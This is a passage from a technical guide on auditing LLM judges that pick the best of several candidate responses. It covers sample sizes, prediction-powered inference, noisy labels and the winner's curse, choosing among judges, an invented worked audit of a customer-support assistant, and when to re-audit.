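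| Labelled prompts | Margin either side of recovery |
|---|---|
| 24 | 32 points |
| 100 | 16 points |
| 500 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |
| 5,000 | 2 points |

Landesberg's 24-prompt pilot found a recovery of 2.2%, but with a margin of error of 32 percentage points, we can conclude little from it. Five hundred prompts are enough to distinguish a poor judge from a good one, but not a recovery of 20% from one of 25%.

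An audit's overall result can be too optimistic for some users. Landesberg's judge, for example, was accurate on 63.7% of comparisons between short responses and 72.8% of those between long ones. A team that needs a separate result for each kind of prompt needs enough labels for each.

If the budget won't cover labeling every candidate, the team can still measure the gain over a random pick by labeling only the judge's pick and one candidate drawn at random from all N for each prompt. Measuring recovery requires all N labels, because any candidate could be the best.

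### Using unlabelled prompts

Prompts without labels can sharpen the estimate a little. *Prediction-powered inference*, the same kind of correction that removes a judge's bias when comparing whole models, uses the labelled prompts to correct predictions made for all of them. Suppose the team has run the judge on n prompts and labelled m of them at random, a set called L. Let $G_x$ be the gain on prompt x, meaning the label of the judge's pick minus the average label, and let $g_x$ be a prediction of that gain from the judge's scores. In the general form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, adapted to this case, the estimate is

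$$\hat G = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{x=1}^{n} g_x \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in L}\big(G_x-\lambda g_x\big)$$

The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. At λ = 0, the estimate is simply the average gain on the labelled prompts.

For example, suppose predicted gains average 0.050 over all 5,000 prompts. Over the 500 labelled prompts, predicted gains average 0.056 and actual gains average 0.040. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.050 + 0.040 − 0.056 = 0.034. The predictions were 0.016 too high on average for the labelled prompts, so the formula subtracts 0.016 from the overall average.

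For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly biased, provided the team didn't train the predictor on the same labels that correct it. A common way to avoid this overlap is to train the predictor on one part of the labelled prompts, correct it with another part, and then swap the two. Landesberg used a related method to estimate the quality of the random pick, the judge's pick and the best pick separately, and then combined the three estimates to get recovery.

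The savings are usually modest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance of such an estimate into a part that shrinks with more unlabelled items and a part that shrinks only with more labels. The second part is large when predictions are poor, and they often are. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's preferences matched people's only 68% of the time. In Landesberg's test, the 492 labels gave an interval about as narrow as 700 would have without predictions, and the benefit was smaller when he used more labels.

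Labelling the prompts on which the judge's top scores were closest made Landesberg's estimates worse than labelling prompts at random. It raised the variance by 20% when he labelled a quarter of the prompts and doubled it when he labelled half. Knowing in advance which prompts had the largest differences in quality would have cut the variance by 45% and 77% respectively, but he couldn't identify them from the judge's scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that concentrating on low-confidence outputs can also under-represent errors among confident ones. A team that labels some prompts with higher probability than others must weight each labelled prompt by one divided by its probability of being labelled.

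Most versions of the method also assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on labels already seen, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Labelling more prompts until the judge passes breaks that assumption.

### When the labels are noisy

Suppose four candidates are all equally good, with a true quality of 0.70, and a rater gives them 0.62, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.75. By these ratings, the best pick is 0.05 better than a random one. That gain is entirely rating error, so no judge could recover it. Across many prompts, errors like these inflate the denominator of recovery.

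The numerator, the measured gain over a random pick, doesn't have this problem. If label errors are independent of the judge's scores, they average out over the judge's picks, so the gain is right on average. This is a good reason to base the decision on the gain and use recovery as a guide to how much a better judge could add.

A second, independent label reduces this error. The team finds the best candidate by the first label and takes its quality from the second. The second rater's errors didn't affect the choice, so they don't inflate the result. The estimate of the best quality is instead too low on average, because the candidate with the highest first label isn't always the best. The table shows both errors under the normal model, for four candidates whose true quality has a spread of 0.100, labels with noise of 0.075 and a judge whose true recovery is 50%.

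| Quality of the best pick taken from | Best pick above average | Judge's gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.103 | 0.051 | 50% |
| The label that picked it | 0.129 | 0.051 | 40% |
| A second, independent label | 0.082 | 0.051 | 63% |

The true recovery lies between the two estimates. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) describes the same pattern whenever an option is chosen by unbiased but noisy scores. On average, the winner's own score overestimates the value of the best option, and a fresh estimate of the winner underestimates it.

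The normal model also gives a correction. It uses the *reliability* of the labels, ρ, which is the share of their within-prompt variance that reflects real differences in quality. With one label, measured recovery is the true recovery times √ρ. With a second label for the best pick, it is the true recovery divided by √ρ. Multiplying the two estimates and taking the square root cancels the error, so measured recoveries of 40% and 62.5% give the true value, √(0.40 × 0.625) = 50%. When the two raters are equally noisy, the within-prompt correlation between their labels estimates ρ.

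Label reliability is often low enough to noticeably reduce the recovery an audit measures. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a reliability of about 0.73 for the average of three raters in HelpSteer2, where almost all the variation lies within prompts. Under the normal model, an audit with those labels would measure a true recovery of 50% as about 43%.

Averaging more labels per candidate also helps, but slowly. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem, choosing the best of 21 language models for each prompt from ten runs of each. Taking the highest measured average overstated the achievable accuracy by up to 8.7%. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

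None of these corrections works if the label and the judge make the same mistakes, because the judge's picks then get inflated labels. A second call to the same labelling model is a poor second label, because it may repeat most of the first call's errors. The second label should come from another person or an unrelated model.

The audit should not use the judge's score for the winner as an estimate of quality, because the winner's curse makes that score too high. The judge's stated uncertainty doesn't solve this. When Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals, the intervals contained the reference label only 74% of the time.

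### Choosing between several judges

A team that tests several judges and keeps the top scorer faces the winner's curse again, because that judge probably had some luck with the sample. If five judges are equally good and each one's measured recovery has an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the top scorer will look about 4 points better than it is, on average.

Testing all the judges on the same prompts reduces this error, because an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all. Reference labels don't depend on the judge, so one labelled set works for every judge. Viakhirev and colleagues tested this with eight configurations of one small language model and a budget of 64 test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the winner's score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each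 answered eight of its own. Part of the improvement comes from having more questions per configuration, which sharing makes possible within the same budget.

The remaining error disappears if the team chooses the judge on one set of prompts and measures its quality on another. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses one group of tasks to set the rule for trusting a judge and a separate group to measure its error once. Splitting the data makes both steps less precise, so it isn't always worthwhile. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the best option in randomised experiments, finds that the bias is largest with small samples and near-ties. When one option is clearly ahead, correcting for the bias or splitting the sample mainly adds noise.

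### A worked audit

The following audit is invented. A company's support assistant drafts replies to customers, and the team is considering drawing four drafts per question and sending the one a judge scores highest. The team decides beforehand that the extra cost is worthwhile if average quality rises by at least 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It samples 500 customer questions, 380 about billing or accounts and 120 about technical faults, and draws four drafts for each. Two support specialists independently label all 2,000 drafts without seeing any scores. Two judges, A and B, then score the drafts from 0 to 100.

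Here are the raw data for two of the questions:

| Question | Draft | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90 | 70 |
| Password reset | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90 | 62 |
| Password reset | 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 85 | 55 |
| Password reset | 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 90 | 66 |
| Disputed refund | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 50 | 48 |
| Disputed refund | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 45 | 71 |
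| Disputed refund | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50 | 60 |
| Disputed refund | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 40 | 35 |

The team values each judge's pick by averaging its two labels. For the refund question, the four drafts average 0.388. Judge A ties drafts 1 and 3 for the top score, and they average 0.375, so its gain over the four-draft average is −0.013. Judge B picks draft 2, at 0.55, for a gain of 0.163. Judge A's scores show that the password question has better drafts than the refund question, but that doesn't help it choose a reply to either.

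To estimate how much the best possible pick would gain over the average draft, the team uses the two specialists' labels separately. On the password question, each specialist's favourite gets 0.90 from that specialist and 0.80 from the other. Over all 500 questions, the favourite scores 0.138 above the average draft on the label that picked it and 0.083 above it on the other. The team's estimate is the square root of the product of these two gains, which is 0.107.

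| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Tie rate | 58% | 12% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31% | 46% |
| Average quality of the pick (random: 0.620) | 0.643 | 0.680 |
| Gain over a random pick, with 95% interval | 0.023 (0.014 to 0.032) | 0.060 (0.051 to 0.069) |
| Recovery | 21% | 56% |

Judge A isn't worth deploying, although the team would have chosen it by global correlation, because the whole interval for its gain lies below the minimum of 0.04. Judge B's interval lies entirely above the minimum. Because the team chose B partly on these results, it also checks each half of the data separately. B is clearly ahead on the first 250 questions, and on the other 250 its gain is 0.058 (0.045 to 0.071), which is still above the minimum.

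The replies are free text, so there is no majority vote to compare with. Sending the longest draft gains only 0.008. A stronger judge that costs ten times as much gains 0.072, but the interval for its lead over B runs from −0.001 to 0.025, so that lead could be chance.

The team had planned to examine the two kinds of question separately. Judge B's gain is 0.076 on billing and account questions, but only 0.010 on technical ones (−0.008 to 0.028). The team therefore uses best-of-4 with Judge B for billing and accounts, and sends a single draft for technical questions until it finds a judge that can tell those drafts apart.

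### When to audit again

An audit applies to the system that the team tested, and some changes require more new work than others:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New generator, instructions or sampling settings | The whole audit, with new candidates and labels |
| Larger N | New candidates and labels, and the curve of quality against N |
| New judge version, judge instructions or scoring scale | Judge scores only, on the stored candidates and labels |
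| New kinds of prompt | A new sample of prompts, with candidates and labels |
| A shift in the tie rate, the length of winners or their scores | A small random sample first, then a full audit if the gain has fallen |

A judge needs a full audit for each new generator because its error rates depend on the outputs it evaluates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that teams can't generally assume error rates measured on one agent will hold for another. It recommends correcting for judge errors only where the labelled data cover the new agent's behaviour. The argument is mathematical and has not yet been tested with live judges.

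A new judge version takes less work to check, because the old labels remain valid. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares neighbouring versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples where one version is right and the other wrong. Suppose the new version picks the best candidate on 30 prompts where the old one didn't, and fails to on 18 prompts where the old one did. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. The paper's tests include only examples where both versions gave a readable verdict. A team should count unreadable replies separately, because an update can make them more common.

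Between audits, the team can label a small random sample of live prompts each week. Checking an ordinary 95% interval every week will eventually produce a false alarm, even if nothing has changed. A *confidence sequence*, which *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends for monitoring, is a series of wider intervals built for repeated checks. If the true value doesn't change, the chance that any of these intervals ever misses it stays below 5%.
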